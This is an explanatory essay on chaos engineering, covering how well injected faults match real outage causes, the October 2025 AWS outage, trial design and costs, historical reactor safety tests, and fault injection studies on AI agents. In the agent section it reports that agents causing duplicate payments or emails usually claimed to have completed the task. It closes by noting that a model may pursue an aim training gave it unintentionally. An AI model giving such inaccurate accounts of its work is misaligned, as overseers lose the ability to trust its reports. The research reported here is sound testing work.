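Fixing the weaknesses that experiments find won't help much if other weaknesses cause the outages. Finding the right ones depends on representativeness, or how closely injected faults resemble natural ones. Most tools leave the choice of fault to the engineer, but Phoebe takes its faults from errors that have already happened in the program under test. It raises very rare errors to a low fixed rate such as 1%, uses the highest recorded rate for errors whose rate fluctuates, and multiplies the rate if it is steady and not too low.

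In *Chaos Engineering in the Wild*, Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues (2025, updated 2026) studied which faults engineers choose to cause by searching the code-sharing site GitHub for projects that use any of ten popular chaos engineering tools. They checked 5,410 candidates by hand, kept 1,275, and counted 2,410 configured faults in those projects. Google's *Results of Postmortem Analysis*, which summarises thousands of reports its engineers wrote after outages, offers a rough comparison.

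| Faults in public projects | Share | Triggers of Google's outages, 2010–2017 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network faults | 44.9% | New version of a program | 37% |
| Stopped servers or programs | 30.0% | New configuration | 31% |
| Exhausted processor, memory or disk | 22.6% | Change in users' behaviour | 9% |
| Faults in the application itself | 2.6% | Processing pipeline | 6% |
| | | Change by a service provider | 5% |
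| | | Declining performance | 5% |
| | | Capacity management | 5% |
| | | Hardware | 2% |

About three-quarters of the injected faults disturb the network or stop something. At Google, over two-thirds of outages began when engineers released new software or changed a setting, and the GitHub study's classification has no category for either. Google lists root causes separately from these triggers, and that list shows a similar mismatch, with software at 41% and network failure below 3%. *Incidents*, an engineer's classification of critical incidents at work, explains that most incidents have several root causes, which the trigger may only have exposed.

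The mismatch is probably smaller than the table suggests. Servers fail all the time at Google, but its software usually handles these failures without anyone noticing, so they never become outages and aren't counted in the 2%. Decades of preparing for broken hardware may partly explain the low figure, and it might rise at a company that stopped preparing. If Alvaro and Tymon are right that callers see much the same symptoms whatever the cause, a bad release in one service can also look like a network fault to its callers.

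The argument applies to the services that depend on a broken service, but not to the broken service itself. If a new version of the login program rejects everyone's password, a well-tested fallback in some other program won't let them in. Engineers could instead test for this kind of failure by releasing a deliberately broken version to a few users, to see whether the automatic checks stop it and how long it takes to restore the old one.

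Chaos experiments also rarely test how systems handle wrong answers. In the GitHub study, only six of the 2,410 faults made code return a wrong value. A plausible wrong answer is much harder for a program to detect than a missing one, so practice with this kind of fault would be useful.

The GitHub data show which faults people configured, but not whether they ran the experiments. Nearly a quarter of the projects were for teaching or learning, and about half of the projects with available data had 50 or fewer recorded changes. The results also depend heavily on the tools. Toxiproxy, the most widely used of the ten, can only disturb network traffic and accounts for 435 of the 1,081 network faults. Large companies keep their code private and may do better. In Gremlin's survey, 48% of respondents named configuration errors as a cause of serious incidents and 39% named bad releases, but networking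 came first at 50%. That ranking fits the injected faults better than Google's figures do. Respondents could name several causes, so the percentages are not shares of all incidents.

The benefit of chaos experiments depends heavily on how well they represent the causes of real outages. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 30% of a company's outages come from the kinds of weakness its experiments can reach. If the experiments find 60% of those weaknesses and engineers fix 80% of what they find, outages fall by 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.8, or about 14%. Most outages would remain, even though the experiments found most of the weaknesses they could reach and engineers fixed most of those found.

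### The Amazon outage of October 2025

The next large outage to test companies' preparations began at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on 19 October 2025, in Amazon's northern Virginia region. InfoQ (2025) reports that it started with a latent fault in the automated system that manages the internet addresses of DynamoDB, the database service that had also failed in September 2015. Programs could no longer look up DynamoDB's address. Other Amazon services relied on DynamoDB, and customers had trouble starting new servers. According to heise online's *AWS Outage* (2025), the messaging service Signal was down for hours.

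Address lookup failures had also locked Facebook's engineers out of their tools in 2021. Such failures made up only 53 of the 2,410 faults in the GitHub study, about 2%.

In principle, the outage was a natural experiment, because it hit companies that had rehearsed losing a region at the same time as companies that had not. Learning from it would require a list of both kinds of company, drawn up beforehand, and measurements of how long each was down. The published accounts mostly describe what went wrong at Amazon and name some of the services that failed. A company's absence from the headlines is poor evidence, as it was for Netflix in April 2011. Companies that rehearse evacuations have usually also paid for a second region, and even a proper comparison would have to allow for that.

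AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) reports that errors from DynamoDB lasted until 2:40 a.m., and that some of the region's load balancers had connection errors from 5:30 a.m. until 2:09 p.m. A company that moved its users away at midnight and brought them back at three, when DynamoDB had recovered, could have exposed them to the load-balancer errors. Drills such as Chaos Kong usually move users out of a region once and back once, without complications. A more realistic drill would include a false recovery, so that staff have to decide when a region is safe to use again.

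Companies that plan to recover by adding capacity in the damaged region could also have trouble starting servers. Netflix avoids this problem by keeping reserve servers running in other regions.

### How many outages a study needs

Outages at any one service are so rare that chance hides most improvements. Suppose a service averages two outages a year, and they occur independently. It will have one or none in about 41% of years even if nothing about it changes. Teams often begin experiments after a bad year, because that is when managers will pay for them, so they are likely to see an improvement even if the experiments do nothing.

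A fair comparison needs two groups of services and enough time. Let a be the number of outages per service-year without experiments, b the number with them, and n the number of service-years observed in each group. When outages are independent, the variance of a count equals its average, so the difference between the two observed rates has a standard error of √((a + b)/n). Researchers conventionally accept a 5% risk of declaring a difference that doesn't exist and want an 80% chance of detecting one that does. For that, the true difference must be about 2.8 standard errors, which gives

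n = 7.85 × (a + b) / (a − b)²

To detect a fall from 2.0 outages a year to 1.5, the study needs about 110 service-years in each group. If outages are rarer, say 0.1 a year falling to 0.075, it needs about 2,200. Both are reductions of a quarter, and both studies would observe the same number of outages: about 220 without experiments and 165 with them. The smaller the improvement, the more outages researchers have to count:

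| Reduction in outages | Outages in the comparison group | Service-years per group at 2.0 a year | Service-years per group at 0.1 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 47 | 24 | 470 |
| 25% | 220 | 110 | 2,200 |
| 14% | about 700 | about 350 | about 7,000 |

The last row uses the 14% from the invented example above. A company that split 100 services evenly between the two groups would need about seven years to detect an effect of that size, and by then it would have rewritten most of the software.

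Real outages are not independent either. When a shared database fails, it may take down 20 services, and counting that as 20 outages would greatly overstate the evidence. If the variance of the counts were twice their average, every number in the table would double.

### A trial that could work

A large company with several hundred services could still run a useful trial, provided that it counted moderate outages as well as disasters. It might go like this:

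1. Sort the services into clusters that depend heavily on one another, and match clusters with similar records of outages.
2. Choose by lot which cluster of each matched pair gets the experiments. Its teams run them every week and have a fixed number of hours to fix what they find.
3. Give the teams in the other clusters the same number of hours to improve reliability by other means, such as design reviews and tests of error-handling code.
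4. Install the same monitoring everywhere, and define an outage in advance by what users experience.
5. Have people who don't know which cluster is which decide whether each incident counts. Include any outage that an experiment causes.
6. After a year, compare the clusters as originally assigned, even if some teams never ran their experiments. Then offer the experiments to the rest.

Without the extra hours in step 3, the trial would measure the combined effect of the experiments and the additional attention, which might help on its own. Equal monitoring matters because experiments often lead teams to improve their alerts. Better alerts reveal outages that would otherwise have gone unrecorded, which could make a successful programme look harmful. The teams that skip their experiments are likely to be the busiest or least organised, so leaving them out in step 6 would make the programme look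 more effective than it is.

Clusters reduce the risk that a fix in one group also helps the other, but they make the trial larger. With ten services in each cluster and a slight correlation of 0.05 between their outages, each group needs about 160 service-years instead of 110, an increase of 45%. A company with 320 services could collect that in a year. A fix to a library that both groups use would still help both, so the trial would understate the benefit.

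At the end, engineers could also inject the same faults into both groups, using faults that neither had practised. This would give a clearer answer from far less data, though only about surviving injected faults. If the clusters that had run experiments did no better even on this test, it would be hard to believe that they had become more reliable in general.

By 2019, Netflix had much of what it needed to run a randomized trial of chaos engineering. Its Monocle tool already selected experiments without waiting for teams to request them, so choosing at random which services to include would have been a small change.

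### Whether it pays

Tucker and colleagues, engineers at Netflix, set out the financial argument in a 2018 article, *The Business Case for Chaos Engineering*. Lori Cameron, summarising it for the publisher, quotes their claim that controlled experiments in production improve availability by eliminating problems "before they manifest as outages". The engineers accept that experiments do some harm, but think it should be orders of magnitude smaller than the harm of the outage prevented. Fossati and colleagues describe the article as using historical data to identify cases where the practice could benefit a business, though past outages show only what a company might have saved.

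The basic sum is simple. In a year, a company gains

(outages × cost of each × share prevented) − harm from experiments − cost of the programme

Suppose a company has two one-hour outages a year and loses $300,000 in each. That loss is not unusual, since a quarter of respondents in a 2024 survey cited by Fossati and colleagues put the cost of an hour of downtime at between $301,000 and $400,000. If a chaos engineering programme costs $150,000 and its experiments cause $10,000 worth of harm, it must prevent about 27% of the outages to break even. With ten such outages a year, it would need to prevent only about 5%. The practice is therefore much more likely to pay for itself at a large company with many costly outages. In every case, though, the result depends on the share of outages prevented, which cannot be determined from the surveys.

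Vendors fill the gap with figures from other sources. Steadybit's online calculator takes its assumed improvements from published case studies and industry reports, so its estimates are only as good as those sources. Gremlin's *Measuring the benefits of Chaos Engineering* acknowledges that it is hard to put a price on an outage that never happened. It suggests using the cost of similar outages but warns that even this can mislead. The practice could still pay for itself despite these problems. The programmes described at Netflix were small, and at a company of that size, a team of four engineers wouldn't have to prevent much downtime to cover its cost.

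AWS's *Investing in chaos engineering as a strategic necessity* recommends measuring the return at first, though AWS hopes companies will eventually treat the practice like cybersecurity and no longer have to keep justifying its cost. AWS sells a fault-injection service, so it would benefit from this change, but the approach is reasonable for very rare disasters. If a company expects a $100 million outage once in 20 years, its average loss is $5 million a year, and a drill that made the outage even 5% less likely would be worth $250,000 a year. But a comparison of companies with and without drills would need about 4,400 years of observation in each group to detect a 25% reduction in outages that rare, so a company has to decide whether to rehearse for them without that data.

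## Two reactor safety tests in April 1986

A badly run drill at Netflix or Meta usually causes an outage at worst. Nuclear engineers have also caused failures on purpose, in equipment that can melt or spread radioactive material if they make a mistake. On 3 April 1986, engineers in Idaho stopped the coolant pumps of a reactor at full power and blocked the automatic shutdown that would normally follow. The reactor shut itself down undamaged. On 26 April, operators at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, ran a test of backup power that ended with the destruction of their reactor.

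A reactor makes heat by splitting uranium atoms. Each split releases neutrons, which split more atoms. Reactivity measures whether this chain reaction is growing or dying away. Power rises when reactivity is positive and holds steady when it is zero. Operators lower reactivity by inserting control rods, which absorb neutrons. A scram is a rapid emergency insertion of these rods. A coolant carries heat away from the fuel, which sits in thin metal tubes called cladding.

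### Stopping the pumps at EBR-II

The Experimental Breeder Reactor II (EBR-II) produced 62.5 megawatts of heat, enough for about 20 megawatts of electricity. Its core and pumps sat in a tank of liquid sodium. *Results and Implications of the EBR-II Inherent Safety Demonstration Tests* (Planchon, Golden and colleagues, 1987) describes two tests run on the same day. In the first, engineers cut the power to the pumps that pushed sodium through the core. In the second, they stopped the separate sodium circuit that carried heat from the tank to the steam generator, so the heat had almost nowhere to go.

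Thermal expansion shut the reactor down both times. As the sodium grew hotter, the materials in the core expanded, more neutrons escaped and the chain reaction died away. But fuel cools as power falls, which adds reactivity, so the core has to warm up enough to offset this increase.

For the second test, the sum is short. Engineers measure reactivity in dollars, and at one dollar the power rises too fast for control rods to catch it. Going from full power to zero gave back 0.30 dollars in EBR-II. Each extra degree Celsius in the sodium entering the core removed about 0.0072 dollars. The temperature rise needed to stop the chain reaction was therefore

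0.30 / 0.0072 ≈ 42°C

(The coefficient is converted from the paper's Fahrenheit figure because its Celsius figure, 0.0022, appears to be a conversion mistake.) *Predicted and measured response of the EBR-II plant* gives the actual rise as about 45°C. The temperature at the top of the core fell.

The first test was harder on the fuel. The pumps took about 95 seconds to stop. The engineers calculated that the hottest cladding might reach 802°C, allowing for uncertainty. The sodium temperature near the top of the core followed the prediction closely, then fell back towards its normal level, and the engineers found no damage.

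EBR-II's metal fuel made this possible. Metal conducts heat well, so the fuel is not much hotter than the sodium around it and adds little reactivity as it cools. Planchon and colleagues say that a core of uranium oxide, a ceramic that conducts heat poorly, would tend to respond much less favourably.

### How the engineers reached full power

The pump test was the last of 19 in which the engineers cut the flow without a scram. In the first six, in May 1985, the reactor ran at 16.7% of full power with the flow reduced to 19%, so each kilogram of sodium carried almost as much heat as at full power. The predicted cladding temperatures were between 613 and 679°C. Unlike a small test of Amazon's caches, these tests preserved the condition that mattered, the ratio of power to flow. They were also safer than tests at full power, because calculations showed that even a sudden stop of the pumps at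 the reduced power would not need a scram.

The engineers compared each result with the prediction before running the next test. They ran the tests that simulated a total blackout at 50% power, then at 70%, 90% and 100%. The last two tests would heat the fuel cladding above its usual limit of 715°C. To check whether the fuel could withstand this, the engineers heated samples in a furnace, then ran a special fuel assembly in the reactor at high temperature until its cladding failed. The assembly leaked some gas but did no further harm, and the results supported a higher limit for short periods.

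They also worked out what would happen if something else broke during a test. The most dangerous possibility was a control rod moving out of the core and adding more reactivity than expansion could remove. To prevent this, they cut power to the motors that moved the rods, but the scram could still drop them.

According to Planchon and colleagues, the engineers bypassed the EBR-II scrams that respond to a loss of flow and installed another that would act if the core became too hot. Idaho National Laboratory's *Integral Fast Reactor Safety Demonstration* is therefore too broad when it says that operators took the reactor's shutdown systems out of service. For the blackout tests, a further device would drop a control rod if the pumps slowed too quickly. Netflix's automatic stop is likewise triggered by harm and doesn't interfere with the fault under test.

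At high power, EBR-II would have needed the temperature scram if the pumps had stopped abruptly. The engineers had rebuilt the pump controls so that energy stored in spinning machinery kept the pumps turning for longer. The test therefore showed only that the reactor could survive a gradual loss of flow without a scram.

A test on EBR-II's predecessor, EBR-I, went wrong in November 1955. Idaho National Laboratory's *Imagining the Worst* (2024) describes how engineers shut off the coolant and disconnected the automatic shutdown system, planning to stop the reactor by hand. An assistant misunderstood the operator and inserted a slow control rod instead of a fast one. The mistake delayed the shutdown by two seconds, and about half the core melted. Heat had bent the fuel rods inwards, which brought the uranium closer together and increased reactivity, the opposite of what happened in EBR-II.

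### What happened at Chernobyl

If a nuclear power station loses outside power, its coolant pumps need another source of electricity until the emergency diesel generators start. Chernobyl's staff wanted to know whether a turbine that was slowing down could power some of the pumps. They were not trying to make the reactor fail or to see how it would behave if it did.

The test plan called for the reactor to produce 700 megawatts of heat. The reactor ran at half power for about 11 hours, and operators were lowering it to the planned level when, just before half past midnight, the power plunged to 30 megawatts. They could raise it only to 200, but went ahead with the test anyway. *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), a revised report by advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, explains why the reactor was so unstable at that point.

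Xenon, a fission product that absorbs neutrons, had built up in the core. The operators withdrew almost all the control rods to keep the chain reaction going. In this type of reactor, the RBMK, graphite slows the neutrons so that they can split more uranium, while the cooling water mainly absorbs them. When the water turns to steam, it absorbs fewer neutrons, so power rises and makes more steam. Other effects normally outweighed this feedback, but not with so few rods in the core. The water entering the core was also close to boiling, so a small disturbance could produce a lot of steam.

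The operators could not easily see the danger. The plant measured how much control the rods still had as a number of "equivalent rods", and the required minimum was 15. The equipment that calculated this number was about 50 metres from the control desk, took 10 to 15 minutes and became unreliable around the time of the test. The operators knew they needed the rods to keep power even across the core, but did not know that withdrawing them made the effect of steam so much stronger.

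The rods had another defect. Each had a length of graphite below its absorbing part, and when the rod was fully withdrawn, 1.25 metres of water lay below the graphite. As the rod came down, the graphite pushed out this water, which had been absorbing neutrons. A scram could therefore add reactivity at the bottom of the core before it removed any. Full insertion took 18 seconds. Engineers had discovered the added reactivity at another Soviet plant, Ignalina, in 1983. The chief designer told the other plants and promised changes, but never made them.

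During the test, the four pumps powered by the turbine slowed, the flow fell and more water boiled. Nobody knows for certain what started the power surge. The IAEA's advisers think the extra steam likely contributed and the scram was probably decisive. Anatoly Dyatlov, who supervised the test, argued in Nuclear Engineering International that they were wrong to claim that a high flow rate had caused boiling at the bottom of the core. He had an interest in defending the operators, but the rods were defective whether or not he was right about the boiling.

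The advisers' first report, in 1986, relied on a Soviet account that put nearly all the blame on the operators. The 1992 report corrects much of it:

| Account in 1986 | Revised finding in 1992 |
|---|---|
| Rules forbade continuous operation below 700 megawatts | No such rule existed, though it should have |
| Blocking the emergency cooling system broke the rules | The chief engineer could approve it and did; it did not affect the accident |
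| Operators disabled the shutdown for low water in the steam drums | It still worked, at the lower of its two settings |
| A shutdown triggered by the loss of both turbines would have saved the reactor | Procedures required operators to block it at low power, and it might have destroyed the reactor anyway |
| Operators had too few control rods in the core | They did, and this was more dangerous than the 1986 report recognised |

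The familiar story that the operators switched off the systems that would have saved them is therefore mostly wrong. The advisers still criticise the operators, who "did not stop and think" when the reactor would not return to 700 megawatts, but changed the test on the spot. The operators also left the emergency cooling blocked during the 11 hours at half power, which had not been part of the plan.

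### Destroying a reactor on purpose

BORAX-I was a small experimental reactor in the Idaho desert, built to find out what happens when the water in a core boils. Steam weakened its chain reaction because the reactor relied on water to slow its neutrons, whereas Chernobyl relied on graphite. Engineers caused power surges in more than 200 experiments, and each time steam stopped the reaction before the fuel melted. They then got permission to destroy the reactor to find the limit of this protection.

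Dietrich reports in *Experimental Investigation of the Self-Limitation of Power During Reactivity Transients* that the experimenters expected to release about 80 megawatt-seconds of energy and melt about 4% of the fuel plates. On 22 July 1954 they ejected a control rod from the core. The reactor released about 135 megawatt-seconds, nearly 70% more than predicted, and most of the core melted. The explosion destroyed the reactor and threw pieces of fuel 200 to 300 feet. According to Idaho National Laboratory, the operator said that one of the control rods was flying through the air.

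Dietrich blames the error on extrapolation. In the milder tests that summer, power took at least 14 milliseconds to grow by a factor of about 2.7. In the last test it took 2.6 milliseconds, slightly longer than planned, so an unexpectedly strong push cannot explain the larger release.

The engineers had taken precautions in case the prediction was wrong. They controlled the reactor from half a mile away and had estimated beforehand that, at worst, the site might be unusable for some weeks. Police stood ready to close the nearby road, and buses were waiting in case of an evacuation. The day before, the meteorologist had called off the test because the wind was wrong, even though official guests had come to see it.

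Smaller steps might have improved the prediction, but they don't reliably give a warning. In later tests on another Idaho reactor, SPERT-I, engineers increased the reactivity each time. McCardell reports that two of these tests melted small parts of the core with no other unusual behaviour. The next test partly melted about 35% of the core, and a sudden burst of pressure destroyed the rest.

### A broken pipe at a sixtieth of the scale

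The Loss-of-Fluid Test (LOFT) reactor, also in Idaho, let researchers study the complete break of a main coolant pipe, an accident that nobody would cause in a commercial plant. According to *LOFT/L3-, Loss of Fluid Test, 7. NRC L3 Small Break LOCA Experiment* (1992), LOFT's core produced 50 megawatts of heat, compared with about 3,000 in a typical large reactor, and its designers reduced most coolant volumes and pipe areas in the same proportion.

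Leach and Linebarger (1979), in *Analysis of LOFT Loss-of-Coolant Experiments L2-2, L2-3, and L3-0*, report two of these tests, the first at about 25 megawatts and the second at 37. The cladding peaked at 516°C in the first and 641°C in the second. In both, water cooled the core again within about nine seconds, which the computer model had not predicted. The researchers adjusted the model until it reproduced the first test, but it still failed to predict the early cooling in the second. The error was on the safe side, because the fuel stayed cooler than predicted. Leach and Linebarger also calculated that a large commercial reactor would probably cool early in the same way, but the model's failure to predict this effect in the tests makes the calculation weak evidence.

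In June 1982 engineers made the accident worse on purpose by turning off the pumps and disconnecting them from their flywheels within a second, to prevent the early cooling. *Quick-Look Report on LOFT Nuclear Experiment L2-5* (Adams, 1982) gives a peak temperature of 804°C. The emergency cooling system had cooled the whole core by 65 seconds, and no fuel rod burst. The model predicted the peak temperature very closely, but it was wrong about how the accident would unfold, putting the peak at 6.6 seconds when it came at 28.5.

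### When a full-power test was defensible

| | Prediction checked | Gradual approach | Known worst case | Means of stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EBR-II | Yes, at each stage | 19 loss-of-flow tests, from 16.7% power | Calculated, including further equipment failures | Independent automatic scram and written limits |
| Chernobyl | Not for the conditions of the test | Operators had little or no experience of those conditions | Not understood by the staff | A scram that could add power |
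| BORAX-I | Only for milder surges | Many small tests, then a large jump | Site unusable for weeks | Could postpone, but not stop once the rod was out |
| LOFT | Partly | Power raised between the first two tests | Limited by the reactor's small size | Scram and emergency cooling, both used in the test |

The BORAX-I engineers could accept a bad prediction because they could tolerate the worst case. EBR-II was a larger plant that its owners wanted to keep, so its engineers needed good predictions, a gradual approach and a way of stopping that did not depend on the effect they were testing. The way of stopping also has to work in the state the test creates. At Chernobyl, the scram probably made things worse in that state, and at EBR-I a spoken instruction was too slow.

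Kotek (2016), in *30th Anniversary of the Experimental Breeder Reactor-II Heat Removal Tests*, writes that EBR-II's engineers deliberately induced the kind of conditions that led to disaster at Chernobyl. The comparison is loose, because EBR-II lost its cooling, while Chernobyl's power rose uncontrollably. The nearest equivalent at EBR-II would have been a control rod moving out of the core, which the engineers had taken care to prevent.

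Chernobyl is therefore poor evidence against causing failures on purpose. It shows that an ordinary test needs the same precautions as a deliberate failure if it puts a dangerous system into an unfamiliar state. The plan no longer applied once the reactor could not reach 700 megawatts. The IAEA's advisers say that staff should stop in that situation until someone has properly reviewed the changes, which at Chernobyl would have meant giving up the test.

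The precautions at EBR-II also limited what engineers could learn from the final test. Planchon and colleagues found that small changes in flow and temperature, together with simple calculations, had been highly reliable guides to what happened at full power. They suggest using such tests on new reactors. The full-power test, which about 60 visitors watched, confirmed that no new behavior appeared at full power, according to *Demonstration of passive safety features in EBR-II*. But the engineers could justify running it only because they already had good reason to expect the result. BORAX-I surprised its engineers more, which they could accept because the reactor was small, remote and due for replacement.

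## Fault injection for AI agents

The most direct way to apply chaos engineering to AI is to test agents. An agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools, which are programs that can search a database, send an email or charge a card. It uses the results to choose its next step, and may also pass work to other agents. Calls to tools and other agents can fail, just as calls between Netflix's services can, so testers delay, corrupt or block them and check whether the agent still finishes the task.

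### Where a fault can go

Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues (2026), in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering*, describe a tool that injects faults at three kinds of place:

| Place | Faults |
|---|---|
| Call to the model | Delay, timeout, network error, refusal because of too many requests, malformed reply |
| Call to a tool | Delay, timeout, missing tool, malformed reply |
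| Message between agents | Delay, loss, missing text |

As with Netflix's request-level tests, a tester can aim the fault narrowly, for example at messages from one agent to another. In a trial on ChatDev, a group of agents that write software together, delaying one message by a second lengthened the run by an average of 59 seconds. The median increase was under seven seconds, so a few very long runs must account for most of that average. Much of the 59 seconds is probably ordinary variation, because agents write something different each time and some runs take far longer than others even without a fault. Agent tests need many runs with and without the fault, for the same reason that ChAP needs a control group.

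### A payment that times out

Suppose an agent tells a payment tool to pay an invoice, and the call times out. There are at least three possibilities:

1. The request never arrived. The agent should send it again.
2. The payment went through, but the confirmation got lost. Sending the request again pays the invoice twice.
3. The request is still waiting somewhere and will go through later. Sending it again pays twice, even if the agent first checks the account and finds no payment.

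The timeout looks the same in all three cases. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested how agents cope, using six simulated services that include billing, email and software deployment. A ledger recorded every action that really took effect. The tasks were routine office jobs, such as billing several customers and telling the finance team, and the instructions asked for every action to happen exactly once. The table gives the share of runs in which an action happened more than once:

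| What happened | What the agent saw | Six leading models | Two weaker models |
|---|---|---|---|
| The action took effect, but the reply got lost | Timeout | 0.5% | 18% |
| The action took effect, but the service reported an error | Server error | 8% | 47% |
| The action took effect 90 seconds after the request | Timeout | 56% | about 70% |
| The network delivered the request twice | Success | 74% | 75% |

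The six models were GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7, all available in September 2026. They did well when a check could give a definite answer, because they nearly always checked before trying again.

Li proves that checking can't solve the late case if the service has no other protection. If an agent always finishes the job within a time T when its first request has vanished, it must send a second request within T. Now suppose the first request instead takes effect at a time δ after the timeout, and the service's records take a further λ to show it. If δ is greater than T + λ, the agent sees the same things in both cases before it sends the second request, so it sends that request in both. In the late case, the customer then pays twice.

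Waiting helps only if the agent knows how late a request can be, and few services publish a limit. Some of Li's agents waited as long as the service's documentation said its records could take to update, but that was too short. For example, if an email goes out after 90 seconds and the search index is two minutes behind, the email won't appear in a search for 210 seconds. An agent that searches two minutes after the timeout may find nothing and send the email again. All 123 agents that waited at least a minute before repeating a late request caused a duplicate.

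The established remedy is an idempotency key, a unique label that the caller attaches to a request. If a second request arrives with the same label, the service returns the first result instead of acting again. When Li made every service accept keys, agents used them in 98% of runs with faults, and duplicates fell from 61% to 9% for late requests and from 74% to 7% for double deliveries. Payments are one of the better-protected cases, because Li's billing service accepted keys from the start, as the payment company Stripe does. The simulated email and deployment services originally didn't accept them.

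The choice of model still made some difference. GPT-6 Astra caused duplicates in 25% of runs with late requests, compared with 72% for Grok 4.7. Astra also completed every task in which the request was lost, so it didn't avoid duplicates just by abandoning tasks. It may have consulted the simulated human operator more often, who always knew the answer, although real operators often won't.

Li also found that a software layer that automatically retried failed requests cut the share of runs in which every action was done exactly once from 72% to 50%. In 90% of the runs with a duplicate action, the agent reported that it had completed the task, so a tester who relied on the agents' reports would have missed most of the harm.

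A key prevents the second payment, but someone may still need to find out whether the first one happened. Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, injected ten kinds of fault into the software that runs an agent, including crashes at chosen moments. The agent performed simple actions on a test database, such as updating a support ticket. In 200 trials with a crash or a repeated request, the full system never repeated an action, while each of three simpler versions repeated an action in 117.

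Xu then switched off the step that checks the database after a crash. There were still no duplicates, but in all 100 trials where the crash came just after the action, the software could not determine whether the action had happened. The fully protected version handled actions at about one-seventh of the speed of the simplest version, and when Xu stopped it from writing its own records, 75 of 100 trials ended without a clear outcome. Xu replayed 96 responses recorded earlier from GLM-5.3 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, so no model reacted to any of these faults. The results are therefore about the surrounding software, and a newer model would probably change them little.

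### Whether a better model copes better

Most of these testers invent their mix of faults, which raises the question, as in ordinary chaos engineering, of whether the faults are representative. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026) bases its mix on real reports. The researchers collected 57,240 discussions of bugs and code changes from 1,774 public repositories of tools that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting tools to models. A language model picked out the failures and sorted them by type, and the researchers injected faults in the same proportions. Of the injected faults, about 71% were explicit error messages, 19% were wrong or malformed answers, and 10% were delays or silence.

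The tests used the 20-billion- and 120-billion-parameter versions of gpt-oss, a family of openly available models from OpenAI. On 25 tasks, the average task-completion score fell from 8.08 out of 10 to 3.23. The larger model lost at least as large a share of its score as the smaller one.

I would be cautious about concluding that size doesn't help. The statistical uncertainty is wide enough to hide a real advantage, and the two models scored almost equally without faults, so the larger one was barely more capable on these tasks to begin with. Over 91% of the fault mix was permanent, meaning that the tool kept failing however often the agent called it. If the only source of flight prices is down, no model can look them up. Much of the fall in scores probably reflects missing information that no agent could have recovered. Iannillo and colleagues call the mix a stress test, because people tend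 to report faults that persist and can be reproduced.

*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) used milder faults, most of which a retry could fix. Its agents booked meetings and flights, answered support requests and placed orders. They ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, which are several generations older than Li's models. With 15–20% of tool calls set to fail, they still completed 98.75% of tasks when the faults were timeouts, 97.5% when replies were incomplete and 93.75% when tools refused requests because they came too often. Gupta concludes that the refusals did the most harm, but each kind of fault had only 80 runs, so the gap between best and worst is four runs, which chance could easily produce. The paper's headline result, a fall from 96.9% to 88.1%, came from rewording the tasks, not from injecting faults.

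Smaller models can also make the opposite mistake and give up too soon. In *Same Error, Different Recovery*, Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) gave open models a temporary error that a retry would probably have fixed. Five of the six models with 7 to 35 billion parameters repeated the call in at most 37% of cases, and one of them never did. Better error messages help, but a general instruction to retry more would bring back the double payments.

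### Wrong data with no error message

Agent testers make tools return wrong values much more often than conventional chaos engineers do, and agents seem weakest against these faults. *AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) tested five agents, built on versions of Gemini, DeepSeek, Llama and GPT-4.1 mini, in 120 scenarios. Each passed between 77 and 105 of them. All five did worst when the data was out of date, contradictory, irrelevant or empty, and the best passed 29 of those 40 scenarios.

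In one test, the user asked for India's current population, and the testers replaced the 2024 figure of about 1.43 billion with the 2011 census figure of 1.21 billion. The tool's reply still included the year, but three of the five agents presented the old number as current. Retrying doesn't help, because the tool returns the same stale figure. On the weakest agent, automatic retries raised the pass rate for timeouts from three in ten to ten in ten, while the rate for stale data stayed at three or four in ten.

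Replies from the model can be incomplete too. AgentChaos' *Evaluate agent robustness before deployment* describes a tool that corrupts these replies in 65 ways. Its developers tried it on five agent systems and four models, and success rates fell by up to 50 percentage points. They list shortened and empty replies among the most harmful faults, ahead of faults that looked more severe, because the agents continued as if the replies were normal.

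In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran more than 29,000 trials on 100 tasks and found that messages between agents have the same weakness. About a fifth of the failures they could fully trace gave no immediate warning. That share was 76% when the fault removed part of a message. The message still looked valid, so the next agent accepted it.

Zhou and colleagues compared three model configurations and three ways of organising the agents. With faults injected, a flat arrangement completed 53% of tasks, while a chain and a hierarchy each completed about 3%. Switching to the flat arrangement rescued 19% to 27% of failed runs, but switching the model rescued less than 5%. Nearly all of the benefit came when one agent handed its evidence to another for checking, because the flat arrangement often gave the checker another route to that evidence. As with any redundancy,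 the protection failed when the same fault hit every route.

Together, these results suggest that a better model helps when it can access the information it needs to recover, such as a payment record it can check or a year printed beside a number. When that information is missing, engineers have to change the tools or the way they connect the agents.

### Mostly outside production

Language models can also plan chaos experiments. *LLM-Powered Fully Automated Chaos Engineering* (Kikuta, Ikeuchi and Tajri, 2025) presents ChaosEater, which uses GPT-4o to choose a hypothesis, inject faults, interpret the result and repair the system's settings. A full cycle took 11 to 25 minutes and cost between $0.21 and $0.84. ChaosEater fixed a small system in all five attempts and a larger one in four of five, but the researchers had planted an obvious weakness in each, such as a server with no spare. They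 restrict it to development systems for security reasons.

Nearly all the agent tests also take place outside production. Li, Xu and Gupta used simulated services, and Iannillo and colleagues recommend using their tool before deployment. AWS's *AGENTREL06-BP03 Regularly test degraded system performance* advises customers to run fault-injection experiments on agents at least monthly, while the environment is "safe to break". Netflix could experiment on viewers because a failed video start does little harm and affects one person. An agent may pay the wrong company or send an email that nobody can take back, so limiting the test to 1% of users limits the harm much less reliably.

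### Faults around the model and within it

All these tests place the fault around the model, in a late reply, a lost message or a wrong number, and treat the model as the component that has to withstand it. When the fault is inside the model, the tools work and the information is correct, but the model still chooses a harmful action, because its judgement is poor or because training has given it an aim its developers didn't intend. Researchers often leave such faults out deliberately. Zhou and colleagues exclude errors in a model's own reasoning, and Iannillo and colleagues exclude faults inside the model.

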